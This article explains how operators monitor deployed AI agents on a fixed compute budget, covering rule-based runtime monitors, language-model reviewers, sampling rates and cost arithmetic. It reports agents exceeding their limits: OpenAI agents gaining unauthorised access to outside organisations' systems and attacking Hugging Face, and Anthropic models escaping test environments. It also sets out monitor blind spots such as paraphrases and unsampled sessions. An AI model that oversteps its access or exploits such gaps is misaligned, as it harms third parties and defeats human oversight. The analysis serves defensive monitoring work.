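# Monitoring deployed AI agents on a fixed compute budget

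## What monitors do and why they are rationed

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in steps, using tools such as a code runner, a browser or a mail account. The user sets a task, and the model proposes a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next call. This repeats until the task ends. Each observable step, such as a tool call, a file write or a message, is called an event, and the events of one task make up a session.

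A monitor is any process that watches events and reports whether a violation has occurred. The operator decides what counts as a violation, which may be a single event, like a payment above a limit, or a pattern across several, like a file of customer records being opened and then mailed out ten steps later. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual input: the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, but none of the model's internal reasoning. A company that runs its own models can give monitors more information. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that also receive the model's available reasoning and readings of its internal activity. A monitor may return a bare verdict, a score or a written explanation.

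Monitoring overhead is the compute used for monitoring as a share of the compute being monitored, and the budget is the most overhead an operator will allow. Agents produce more activity than any staff could read, and the monitors that come closest to a human reader are models that take a lot of compute to run, so operators ration their use.

### One rule, checked event by event

The most exact monitors come from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a program's actual run against a precise statement of what the program may do. Classical verification is an attempt to prove something about every possible run of a system. Runtime verification is easier because it checks only whether one given run obeys the specification, as Henzinger and Saraç (2021) point out in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*. They link interest in it to the fact that systems, including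 neural networks, are growing in complexity faster than proof methods improve. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise treats runtime verification as a complement to proof for software that contains a language model, where proving something about the whole system is currently impractical.

An automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, can check the rule "no file is deleted before approval". The automaton below starts in *waiting* and moves once per event.

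| Current state | After an approval | After a deletion | After any other event | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting | Don't know yet |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the agent reads a file, deletes a file and then receives approval. The read leaves the machine in *waiting*. The deletion moves it to *violated*, and the approval doesn't change that, because no later event can undo a deletion made before approval. If the approval comes before the deletion, the machine reaches *approved* and stays there. Henzinger and Saraç list the same three verdicts for runtime verification in general. The machine stores only its current state, and each event takes one table lookup, however long the session has become.

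*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes the general form of a monitor as a set of states, a starting state, a set of possible inputs, a function that maps the current state and next input to a new state, and a function that maps each state to a verdict or to none. Ferrando cautions that an agent's statement that the user has approved a deletion is not evidence of approval, so a trusted part of the surrounding software has to supply the approval event as an input.

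Real rules usually specify which item was approved. Kekatos and colleagues write the deletion rule as □∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)), which means that whenever an event destroys an item a, an approval of a has already occurred. The monitor now needs more than three states because it has to store which items have been approved, but it still checks one event at a time. They ran such rules over recorded sessions. One session has four calls: search a database, read, confirm a deletion, and delete. The monitor discards the two read-only calls, matches the deletion to the earlier approval and raises no alarm. In another session, data leaves the system with no approval anywhere in the record, and the monitor raises an alarm.

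This memory gives monitors an advantage over filters that inspect one call at a time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. A filter without memory let six of nine attacks through and refused at least one call in three of nine legitimate sessions. Monitors that combined the session's history with location data and a check on text stopped all nine attacks and refused nothing legitimate. The team designed the attacks against its own rules, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would stop other attacks.

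### Watching an action and holding it

A monitor can review an agent's action after it happens or before it runs. In Ferrando's terms, an observation event reports activity and lets it proceed, while software sends a decision event before an operation runs and holds the operation until the monitors answer. A verdict on an observation event can still trigger an alert or a shutdown, but it comes too late to prevent the reported action, such as deleting a file.

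Security engineers call a component that holds operations in this way a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that applies the idea to agents' tool calls, adopts the computer scientist Schneider's result that such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation is detectable at a definite point in the sequence of events. The deletion rule meets this condition. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of a rule that does not: a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor has to allow or block the payment before any confirmation can arrive. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a legitimate transaction.

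Holding also changes what the automaton should track. If the agent attempts a deletion without approval and the software blocks it, an automaton that tracks attempts stays in *violated* permanently. Software that blocks on that verdict will then refuse every later request, even approved ones. Ferrando proposes checking each new request against the relevant history, including the effects that actually occurred, and using a separate audit monitor to record the failed attempt.

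In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues used a gate that tried each proposed call on a shadow copy of the simulated world and committed it only if the verdict allowed. Such a gate protects only the tools connected to it, and three tools could place a casualty's record in a forbidden location without passing through it until the team closed this gap. The gate also interfered with legitimate work. With a small language model as planner, it refused an average of 4.6 calls per session over twelve sessions with no planted malicious instructions.

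### Coverage, sensitivity and false positives

A clean verdict means little unless the reader knows how much the monitor examined and how often it errs. In a hypothetical example, an operator has 10,000 sessions, 50 of which contain a violation, and a monitor examines 2,000 sessions picked at random.

| | Sessions with a violation | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 8 | 40 | 48 |
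| Examined, not flagged | 2 | 1,950 | 1,952 |
| Not examined | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines, here 20 percent of sessions. If the examined sessions had fewer events than average, coverage measured in events would be lower. Sensitivity is the probability that the monitor flags a violation it has examined, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the probability that it flags harmless activity it has examined, here 40 out of 1,990, or about 2 percent. The operator learns of 8 of the 50 violations. Five in every six flags are on harmless sessions, despite the low false positive rate, because harmless sessions are much more common than sessions with violations.

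Measured figures can be much worse. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which planted instructions try to divert an agent from tasks such as banking and travel booking. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, all of the form "no risky action before approval", to its recorded runs of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (a sensitivity of 70.1 percent) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (a false positive rate of 29.3 percent). On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs. They flagged so many harmless runs because AgentDojo doesn't log approvals, so a rule that requires an earlier approval flags every payment, proper or not. At this error rate, the team considers the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for automatic blocking.

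### Rules in microseconds, reviewers in seconds

Rule-based monitors for agents use very little compute. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues took 65,000 timings on a single thread of an Apple M4 Pro computer and found a mean of 5.2 microseconds per event, a median of 4.9 and a 99th percentile of 13.3. Simple lookups took around 1.4 microseconds, but calls involving geography or the location of records took longer because the monitor had to search for a shortest path. The timings exclude network delay and the time the agent's own model takes to run.

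Other rule engines are also fast. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports single-digit microseconds per decision, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median server-side time of 0.19 milliseconds, including queuing, with 32 agents running at once. Calling the monitor can take longer than the check itself. In Ferrando's benchmark, a guarded tool call took 298 microseconds with no monitor attached and 574 microseconds with one that returned its answer immediately.

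A reviewer is a language model that reads a session and judges whether it contains a violation, so every review uses compute. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that fixed checks added under 10 milliseconds per session, while each call to a language-model judge took 1.2 seconds on average. That judge evaluates one action at a time. A reviewer that reads whole sessions has more text to process and needs more compute as sessions get longer. OpenAI, whose more compute-intensive monitoring stages examine the full sequence of activity, puts its monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent of the compute used to run the monitored models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern, which suits watching sessions far better than holding actions until they are reviewed.

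The extra computing lets a monitor judge what text means. Ray imagines an assistant that handles mail and payments under three policies: payments to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap, the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes access, and it must never mail personal data to anyone off an approved list. A counter can check the first policy exactly and a stored flag can check the second, but deciding whether a passage contains personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes. The evacuation study used a fixed list of cue words as the judge. The list is fast, but its makers acknowledge that a paraphrase defeats it.

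Language-model judges both miss harmful cases and flag harmless ones. Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions, 35 of which were malicious. One judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had its alarm threshold set to miss at most a tenth of the malicious instructions. It missed about 1 percent of them and flagged 78 percent of the harmless ones. A reviewer in real use may do better, because the small number of malicious examples forced a cautious threshold and the instructions lacked the context of a full session. Still, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error when harmless and harmful cases receive overlapping scores.

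Someone also has to write the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatically translating plain-language policies tends to produce rules that are well formed but don't match the policy's meaning. *AgentLTL* (2026) avoids this translation by having users write constraints directly over the agent's tool calls. Of the formal approaches in the survey, runtime monitoring is the most mature and the only one with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

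### Why ordinary software often runs unmonitored

These checks take little compute, but runtime verification still has a serious overhead problem in ordinary software, and many programs go into production with their monitors off.

Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, measured how much monitoring slows down tests in 1,544 open-source Java projects. They ran each project's tests with and without JavaMOP, a monitoring tool, which checked 160 rules about the correct use of Java's standard library. One rule requires a program to hold a shared collection's lock while it steps through the collection. With monitoring on, the median project's tests took 7.9 times as long. The mean was 23.6 times and the maximum 5,002.9 times. One project's tests, which normally finish in 47 seconds, took more than a day. In 40.9 percent of projects,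 monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds, a delay that earlier research had called acceptable.

Instrumentation, which inserts code that signals events to the monitor, took 60.5 percent of the time. Almost all the monitors (99.87 percent) were redundant because they repeated checks that other monitors had already made on the same path through the program, so they could not reveal new bugs. Neither finding transfers directly to production, where a program is instrumented only once, at startup, and a repeated check can stop a new violation. But in the few projects with the highest overheads, handling events took most of the time, and a deployed program would continue to incur that overhead for as long as it ran.

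Agents generate far fewer events than the Java programs do. The median Java project signalled about 160,000 events, and the median test run without monitoring lasted two seconds. An average session in *Agent-Sentry*'s benchmark contains two tool calls that act on the outside world, and the agent has to run a large model to produce them. Checking rules for a few microseconds per event adds almost nothing to that computation, so an operator can check every event. Compute becomes scarce again when the operator adds a reviewer, because the reviewer also has to run a model.

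### Accepting a cap, or losing nothing

One of the two classical responses in runtime verification to monitoring that uses too many resources is to cap the overhead and monitor as much as the cap allows, as in research on monitoring with controllable overhead. The operator then knows the overhead in advance but has to estimate what the monitor missed. A monitor can also stay under a cap by giving less precise answers instead of skipping events. Henzinger and Saraç show that a monitor needs four counters to track the exact longest response time for each of two types of request. With three, it can still track one type exactly, and its figure for the other may be too low but is never too high.

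The second response, pursued in work on selective monitoring, is to look for the least monitoring that still gives the correct verdict. The deletion automaton shows how this is possible. Once it reaches *approved*, no later event can change the verdict, so the monitor can switch off. While it is in *waiting*, only approvals and deletions matter, so the monitor can skip other events if a filter that uses less compute sorts them first. Both savings come from the automaton's table of states. A reviewer that judges whether a message gives away personal data has no such table, so nobody can prove in advance that the next message is safe to skip. For reviewers, operators therefore mostly have to work with a cap.

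## Working out the cost and setting the budget

An operator who caps monitoring has to predict how much compute each monitor will use. That depends on how many sessions the monitor examines and how much compute each examination takes:

overhead = (c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + cₙkₙ) / a

For each monitor, c is the share of sessions it examines and k is the average compute it uses per examined session. The agents' own average compute per session is a. If a monitor examines a quarter of sessions and k is 8 percent of a, it adds 2 percentage points to the overhead. Operators need to measure k on the sessions the monitor will examine. If they measure it on a random batch but send the monitor only the longest sessions, they will go over budget.

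### What one review costs

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The compute needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the numerical values set in training) that the model uses to process each token. A reviewer that uses a tenth as many parameters as the agent's model needs about a tenth of the compute per token, but it may miss violations that a larger reviewer would catch.

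A model takes less chip time to read a token than to write one. It can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to write new ones one at a time because each depends on those before it. While it writes, much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle as parameters load from memory. Providers typically charge several times more for a written token than for a read one. Reviewers benefit from this difference because they mostly read and can give a verdict in a few words, whereas an agent writes out its reasoning and tool calls. Asking for a long explanation with every verdict reduces this benefit.

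Caching reduces the compute needed to process the same text again. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token. If the server keeps these results and the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model has to process only what is new. Agents depend on this because every step adds a little to a history the model has already read. A reviewer can cache its own earlier reading too, but a reviewer built on a different model can't use the agent's cache. Cached results take up memory, so servers discard them after a while, and a reviewer that returns to a session hours later may have to process the whole session again.

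How often the reviewer rereads a session can affect the cost more than any of this. Suppose a session has 40 actions of 1,000 tokens each, including the tool's result. A reviewer that reads the session once, at the end, reads 40,000 tokens. If it reads the session so far after every 10 actions, it reads 10,000 tokens, then 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, or 100,000 in all. If it does so after every action, it reads 820,000. In general, a reviewer that reads the session so far after every m actions reads t × n × (n/m + 1) / 2 tokens, for n actions of t tokens each. Doubling the session to 80 actions doubles the tokens read in a single reading at the end, but almost quadruples the total for reading after every action, to 3.24 million.

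Converting tokens into overhead takes a few more illustrative assumptions. Suppose the agent wrote 10,000 of the 40,000 tokens and the other 30,000 were tool results. Suppose also that writing a token costs five times as much as reading a fresh one, and that reading a cached token costs a tenth as much as reading a fresh one. The agent's session then costs as much as reading 158,000 fresh tokens: 50,000 for the writing, 30,000 for the tool results and 78,000 for rereading its cached history at each step. The reviewer runs on a smaller model that costs 40 percent as much per token, and it writes a 200-token verdict after each reading.

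| When the reviewer reads the session so far | Tokens read | Cost without caching, as a share of the agent's | Cost with caching, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 40,000 | 10% | 10% |
| After every 10 actions | 100,000 | 26% | 13% |
| After every action | 820,000 | 218% | 40% |

Without caching, the reviewer that reads after every action uses more than twice as much compute as the agent it checks. Caching removes most of that compute, but the reviewer still uses four times as much as it would for a single reading. The operator could instead show the reviewer only the newest actions each time, which keeps the total at 40,000 tokens. But if the agent opens a file of customer records at action 5 and mails it out at action 35, a reviewer that no longer has action 5 may not recognise the violation.

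### An example deployment

In an invented example, a deployment's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of which contain a violation. One unit is the compute needed to produce an average session, so the agents use 100,000 units a day. The operator has three monitors. The first is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the agent model's internal activity while it runs. The second is a reviewer that reads a session once. The third is an investigating agent, which can take many steps to check a suspicious session against files and logs.

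| Monitor | Units per session examined | Overhead if it examines every session | Sessions a day it could examine on 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.001 | 0.1% | All 100,000, with 1,900 units left over |
| Reviewer | 0.1 | 10% | 20,000 |
| Investigating agent | 1 | 100% | 2,000 |

The operator sets the budget at 2 percent, or 2,000 units a day. If the operator uses only the reviewer, that is enough to review 20,000 sessions a day, or 20 percent of them. The operator could also split the budget by running a probe on every session, a reviewer on 15 percent of sessions and an investigating agent on 0.4 percent, which also uses 2 percent: (1 × 0.001) + (0.15 × 0.1) + (0.004 × 1) = 0.02.

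Whether 2 percent is the right amount depends on how much catching a violation is worth. A random sample of 20,000 sessions contains, on average, two of the day's ten violations. Even a reviewer that never missed a violation would therefore use 1,000 units for each one it found, so the review is justified only if finding a violation is worth more than the compute for 1,000 sessions. Finding an unauthorised bank transfer might well be worth that much, but finding a file saved in the wrong folder probably isn't.

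This comparison doesn't show how many reviews to run. When sessions are picked at random, every review has the same chance of finding a violation, so if the first 20,000 reviews are worth their cost, the other 80,000 should be too. In practice, the first few discoveries are often worth more than later ones because they reveal a fault that the operator can then fix for all sessions. The operator may also have no compute left for more reviews, or too few staff to follow up more flags.

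### What OpenAI's 20 percent covers

OpenAI's 20 percent estimate, published on August 18, 2026, is the best public figure for a real system. It is a share of inference compute, which is used to run a model rather than to adjust its parameters in training, and it applies only to specific workloads. OpenAI requires the monitoring for models at least as capable as its model Sol, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. After concluding on August 7 that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools.

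OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but gives no range. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company also didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors. Without that share, the 20 percent can't be converted into a percentage of everything the company runs. If the monitored work were half of all its inference, the overhead would be 10 percent of the total. The 20 percent is also measured against a base that excludes the compute used to update the model during reinforcement learning. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

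The estimate in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers a whole system, from activation probes through a reviewer to investigating agents. In the invented deployment, 20 percent would be 20,000 units a day, enough for a probe and a reviewer on every session plus 9,900 investigations. OpenAI's real costs per session may be quite different, but the example shows roughly how much more a 20 percent budget allows than a 2 percent one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable percentage, so operators have no industry norm to copy.

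A company that owns its chips gives up some other work to monitor its agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. An operator that rents its models pays in money, and monitoring's share of the total can differ when measured in money rather than compute. Running 100 agents continuously for 30 days on a large codebase costs between $300,000 and $1.3 million depending on execution speed, according to The Next Web's article on the programmer Peter Steinberger's bill, *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*.

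Two percent of that bill would be between $6,000 and $26,000 a month. But monitors that read sessions after they end don't need to run fast, so the operator could pay a lower rate for them. If the operator paid the top rate for the agents and the lowest rate for the monitors, and the rates differed only because of speed, monitors using 2 percent as much compute as the agents would cost about $6,000 a month, less than half a percent of the agents' $1.3 million. Operators comparing overheads therefore need to know whether each figure is a share of compute or of spending.

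### A fixed sum or a fixed percentage

A budget can be a fixed sum, such as 2,000 units a day, or a fixed percentage of the agents' compute, such as 2 percent. The two are equal on the first day, but the percentage budget then grows with the agents' work, which can increase very quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending rises from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

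If sessions in the invented deployment doubled every month, and violations stayed at one in 10,000, the two kinds of budget would give these results:

| Months elapsed | Sessions a day | Violations a day | Fixed sum of 2,000 units: share of sessions reviewed | Fixed sum: violations among reviewed sessions | Fixed 2 percent: units a day | Fixed 2 percent: violations among reviewed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
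| 0 | 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 20 | 10% | 4 × ½ = 2 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 80 | 2.5% | 2 | 16,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 6,400,000 | 640 | 0.3% | 2 | 128,000 | 128 |

With the fixed sum, the operator still finds at most about two violations a day, while the number it misses rises from 8 to 638. An operator who tracked only the violations it found would see no change. With the fixed percentage, the operator still covers 20 percent of sessions, but its monitoring bill rises 64-fold in half a year.

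Epoch AI measured spending, which can rise even if the number of sessions doesn't, because sessions get longer or run on a more expensive model. Longer sessions also mean that a fixed budget covers fewer reviews, since each review uses more tokens. Monthly doubling can't last, because twelve doublings would multiply use by 4,096, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Even if sessions grew at that slower rate, a fixed budget that covers 20 percent of them now would cover only 4.3 percent after a year.

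### Reviewing the records later

An operator can also store the sessions it doesn't review and go back to them if a problem emerges later. This keeps daily overhead low, but the backlog grows. In the invented deployment, 80,000 sessions a day go unreviewed. After 90 days the operator has 7.2 million of them, and reviewing them all would take 720,000 units, or 360 days of the monitoring budget.

OpenAI took on a review of this kind in autumn 2026, after learning that its agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had 50 petabytes of records to review and was spending more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. OpenAI calculated that one person reading without a break would need about 66 million years to get through that much plain English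 text. It used AI to search the records month by month for cases where models had accessed or changed websites or had used passwords and other credentials.

A rough calculation suggests that having AI read all of this closely would cost too much. At four bytes per token, 50 petabytes of text would be 12.5 quadrillion tokens. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading them once would cost $1.25 billion, or almost seven years of spending at $500,000 a day. Some of the records are probably not text, and cheaper filters can discard much of the rest, but a company in this position still has to choose what to read closely, as it would with live monitoring.

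The results also arrive late. OpenAI discovered on September 29 that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had targeted them, and it expected to find more cases, some months old. A review this late can help the affected organisations fix their systems, but it can't prevent the access.

*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. That is one incident in about 47,000 runs. Cross doesn't give the cost of the search, but at the invented deployment's 0.1 units per review, a similar search would use about 4,700 units for each incident found. Evaluation runs aren't typical of ordinary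 use, so this rate is a poor guide to other deployments, but an operator may have to review tens of thousands of runs to find one serious case.

### A share of what?

The same budget can produce very different coverage figures depending on whether the operator counts actions or sessions. Suppose that, of the 100,000 daily sessions in the invented deployment, 90,000 have 10 actions and 10,000 have 200. That makes 2.9 million actions a day, or an average of 29 per session. If a review uses budget in proportion to the session's length, 2,000 units are enough to review 580,000 actions, which could be 58,000 short sessions or 2,900 long ones. Either way, the reviewer examines 20 percent of actions, but this is 58 percent of sessions in the first case and 2.9 percent in the second.

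Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If violations are equally likely in every action, an operator will find about the same number with either choice. If most violations happen late in long sessions, the operator reporting 58 percent will find hardly any of them.

The denominator also depends on which agents the operator counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes an October 2026 estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR of how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, meaning that the company intended to send it to a monitor. The estimate covers traffic through the Responses API (an interface for running OpenAI's models) from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. METR estimated that, as of July 21, roughly 75 to 94 percent of this traffic was eligible, compared with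 99.2 percent of the part used by the company's internal Codex coding agents. These figures are upper limits on the share that monitors examined, since they count all traffic the company intended to monitor.

An agent missing from the operator's list lowers the true coverage without changing the reported figure, so outside evaluators may want to establish the full list of deployments before they test any monitor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about a developer's monitoring for independent evaluators to test from inside the company. The first is that monitors cover all internal deployment contexts.

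### Delay, staff time and privacy

As well as a compute budget, operators have to set a limit on how long a violation may go unnoticed. A shorter limit requires more frequent readings. If each action in the 40-action session takes three minutes, the session lasts two hours. A reviewer that reads only at the end will reach a violation about an hour after it happens, on average. Reading after every 10 actions cuts the average wait to about 14 minutes, and reading after every action leaves only the time the review itself takes. With caching, these three schedules use compute equal to 10, 13 and 40 percent of the agent's, respectively. A target for fast alerts may cover only part of the wait. OpenAI's 30-minute target, for instance, starts when its monitors raise a concern.

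Staff time can run out before compute does. If the reviewer in the invented deployment wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless sessions, its 20,000 daily reviews produce about 400 false alarms and at most two real violations. At 15 minutes each, the false alarms would take staff 100 hours a day, or full-time work for about 13 people. If the number of sessions doubles every month and the operator keeps reviewing the same percentage, there would be 25,600 false alarms a day after six months. An operator with a small team may do better to use part of its compute for a second automated check that removes false alarms than for more first reviews.

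Serious incidents take even more time. When METR (2026) investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a message board. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person would need almost 11 working weeks to review the transcripts alone. METR says that the incident's scale and complexity limited its investigation, and that finding all the relevant activity was not trivial.

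The people who start the agents can't fill the gap by watching them. Inside OpenAI, users at the 99th percentile ran agents for 71 hours per day in the week ending June 11, 2026, which takes at least three agents working in parallel around the clock. The figure comes from Vaughan (2026), a blogger's summary of OpenAI's research on how people use Codex.

Privacy limits what the operator may examine. Customers' sessions can contain medical records, trade secrets or private mail, and a contract or law may forbid staff to read them. A partial solution is to have software label the text and show staff only the labels. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's research on Codex used an automated pipeline to classify customers' requests without researchers reading the messages. It used a 0.1 percent sample of individual users to estimate how complex their tasks were, and samples of 3 to 4 percent of requests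 to identify types of user. Those labels were enough for usage statistics, but someone deciding whether a flagged session contains a real violation usually needs to see what the agent did.

Coverage also depends on whether it counts sessions that nobody is allowed to review. Suppose contracts put 30,000 of the invented deployment's 100,000 daily sessions off limits, and the compute budget still allows 20,000 reviews. Coverage is then 29 percent of the reviewable sessions and 20 percent of all sessions. If violations are equally common in both groups, three of the ten daily violations occur in sessions that can't be reviewed, and a larger compute budget won't help find them.

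## Choosing the sampling rate and the unit to sample

An operator who can't review every session has to choose some of them, and the simplest fair way is to choose at random. Random choice also lets the operator calculate in advance how likely the monitor is to catch a violation. The sampling rate, r, is the probability that the monitor examines a given unit of activity, which can be a single event, a whole session or all the work of one agent. The unit can matter more than the rate. When a monitor samples 20 percent of activity, its chance of catching the same violation can be 20 percent with one unit and under 1 percent with another.

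### What each sampling rate catches

To catch a violation, a monitor has to examine it and then flag it. The first happens with probability r and the second with probability s, the monitor's sensitivity, so the monitor catches a single violation with probability rs. It misses k independent violations in a row with probability (1 − rs)^k. The chance that it catches at least one of them is therefore

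P = 1 − (1 − rs)^k

The first catch comes at the nth violation with probability (1 − rs)^(n − 1) × rs, so the expected number of violations up to and including the first catch is 1/(rs).

The table applies these formulas to the example deployment's reviewer, which adds 10 percent overhead if it reads every session. Its sensitivity here is 80 percent.

| Sampling rate | Overhead | Chance of catching a single violation | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Average number of violations up to the first catch |
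|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 4% | 33.5% | 25 |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 2% | 16% | 82.5% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 4% | 32% | 97.9% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 10% | 80% | over 99.9% | 1.25 |

Halving a 2 percent budget halves the chance of catching a single violation, from 16 to 8 percent, but lowers the chance of catching at least one of ten only from 82.5 to 56.6 percent. An operator with a small budget can therefore learn that agents keep doing something wrong, but will probably miss a violation that happens only once. The operator may also be late to catch repeated violations. At a 20 percent sampling rate, about five violations go uncaught, on average, before the first catch, and it takes 14 violations for the chance of catching at least one to reach 90 percent.

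The number of violations caught also varies by chance. The example deployment has ten violations a day, so a 20 percent sample catches none of them on about one day in six, even though the agents are behaving as usual. Mertz and Nunes (2021) note in *Tigris*, which describes a framework for monitoring software, that random sampling limits overhead but the smaller set of records may represent the whole poorly.

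### Spreading the checks over many runs

*Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) uses the same arithmetic to find bugs in programs with many users. Its method inserts checks throughout a program, each of which runs with a small, independent probability, such as 1 in 1,000. Each user's copy then does little extra work, and a central server combines the results.

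If a bug appears in one run in 100 and a check samples it at a rate of 1 in 1,000, each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the bug. Liblit and colleagues calculated that 230,258 runs give a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Microsoft had sold 60 million Office XP licences in a year, and if each licensee opened Word twice a week, they would produce that many runs every 19 minutes. The example deployment, with 100,000 sessions a day, would take a little over two days to produce them.

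Independent sampling also avoids the risk that some checks never run, which arises when sampling at a fixed interval. If a loop contains two checks, a counter set to every hundredth check will run one of them on every fiftieth pass and never run the other. Similarly, if five nightly agent jobs always start in the same order, an operator who reviews every fifth session will review the same job every night.

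Deciding at random whether to run each check takes time too. To reduce that time, the team had the program draw a random number of checks to skip before the next sample. Until then, the program could run a faster copy of its code with the checks removed. With every check on, 13 test programs slowed by between 2 and 181 percent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, most slowed by less than 10 percent. But one program slowed by 17 percent with every check on and by 46 percent when it ran only 1 in 100, because sampling the checks took more time than it saved. For the same reason, an operator gains little from sampling fast rule checks on agents' tool calls, whereas a reviewer takes so much longer that the time spent on the random draw is negligible.

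The method can also identify the cause of a repeated fault. In a test on an encryption program with a known bug, the researchers collected 2,990 sampled runs, 88 of which crashed. They began with 1,710 conditions that might explain the crashes and kept only those that appeared in a crashed run and never in a successful one. Two conditions remained, and one pointed directly to the bug, a missing check for the end of the user's input.

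These results depend on many users running the same program and hitting the same bug. Agents partly meet that requirement. Sessions that use the same model and tools can repeat a mistake, such as retrying a payment that has already gone through, but an agent may never repeat a transfer it made in response to an unusual email. Liblit and colleagues also kept their reports small by storing only how often each condition was true, which discarded the order of events. An operator who sees a record of one approval and one deletion can't tell whether the approval came first, so agent records need to keep the order.

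### Violations that repetition doesn't expose

The formula for k violations assumes that the monitor flags each one independently. This assumption fails if the monitor always misses a particular kind of violation. Suppose a monitor flags every message that contains personal data in its original wording but never flags a paraphrase. If 80 percent of leaks use the original wording, the monitor's average sensitivity is 80 percent, as in the table.

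Now suppose one faulty agent leaks data ten times, always in the same way, and there is an 80 percent chance that the reviewer can recognise that kind of leak. A 20 percent sample includes at least one of the leaks with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, so the reviewer catches the agent with probability 0.8 × 0.89, or 71 percent, compared with 82.5 percent under the independence assumption. After 50 leaks, the independent formula gives 99.98 percent, but the true probability is 80 percent. It can't exceed 80 percent however often the agent repeats the leak, even if the reviewer checks every session.

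If sensitivity varies between kinds of violation, the operator has to calculate the catch probability for each kind and then average the results. Using the average sensitivity in the formula overestimates the probability whenever the k violations are all of one kind. This matters for agents because sessions running the same model can repeat one fault thousands of times, and the repeats make a catch more likely only if the reviewer can recognise the fault. To raise the ceiling on the catch probability, the operator has to add a monitor that makes different mistakes.

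### Events, sessions and larger units

Suppose an agent opens a file of customer records, compresses it and mails it out. Each step looks harmless on its own, so the monitor recognises the violation only if it sees all three. If it samples events independently at 20 percent, it sees all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If it samples whole sessions at 20 percent, that probability is 20 percent, because it sees either all three steps or none. In general, if recognising a violation requires m events, the monitor sees them all with probability r^m when it samples events at rate r, and with probability r when it samples sessions at that rate. Halving the rate to 10 percent lowers the probability in this example to 0.1 percent with event sampling and 10 percent with session sampling.

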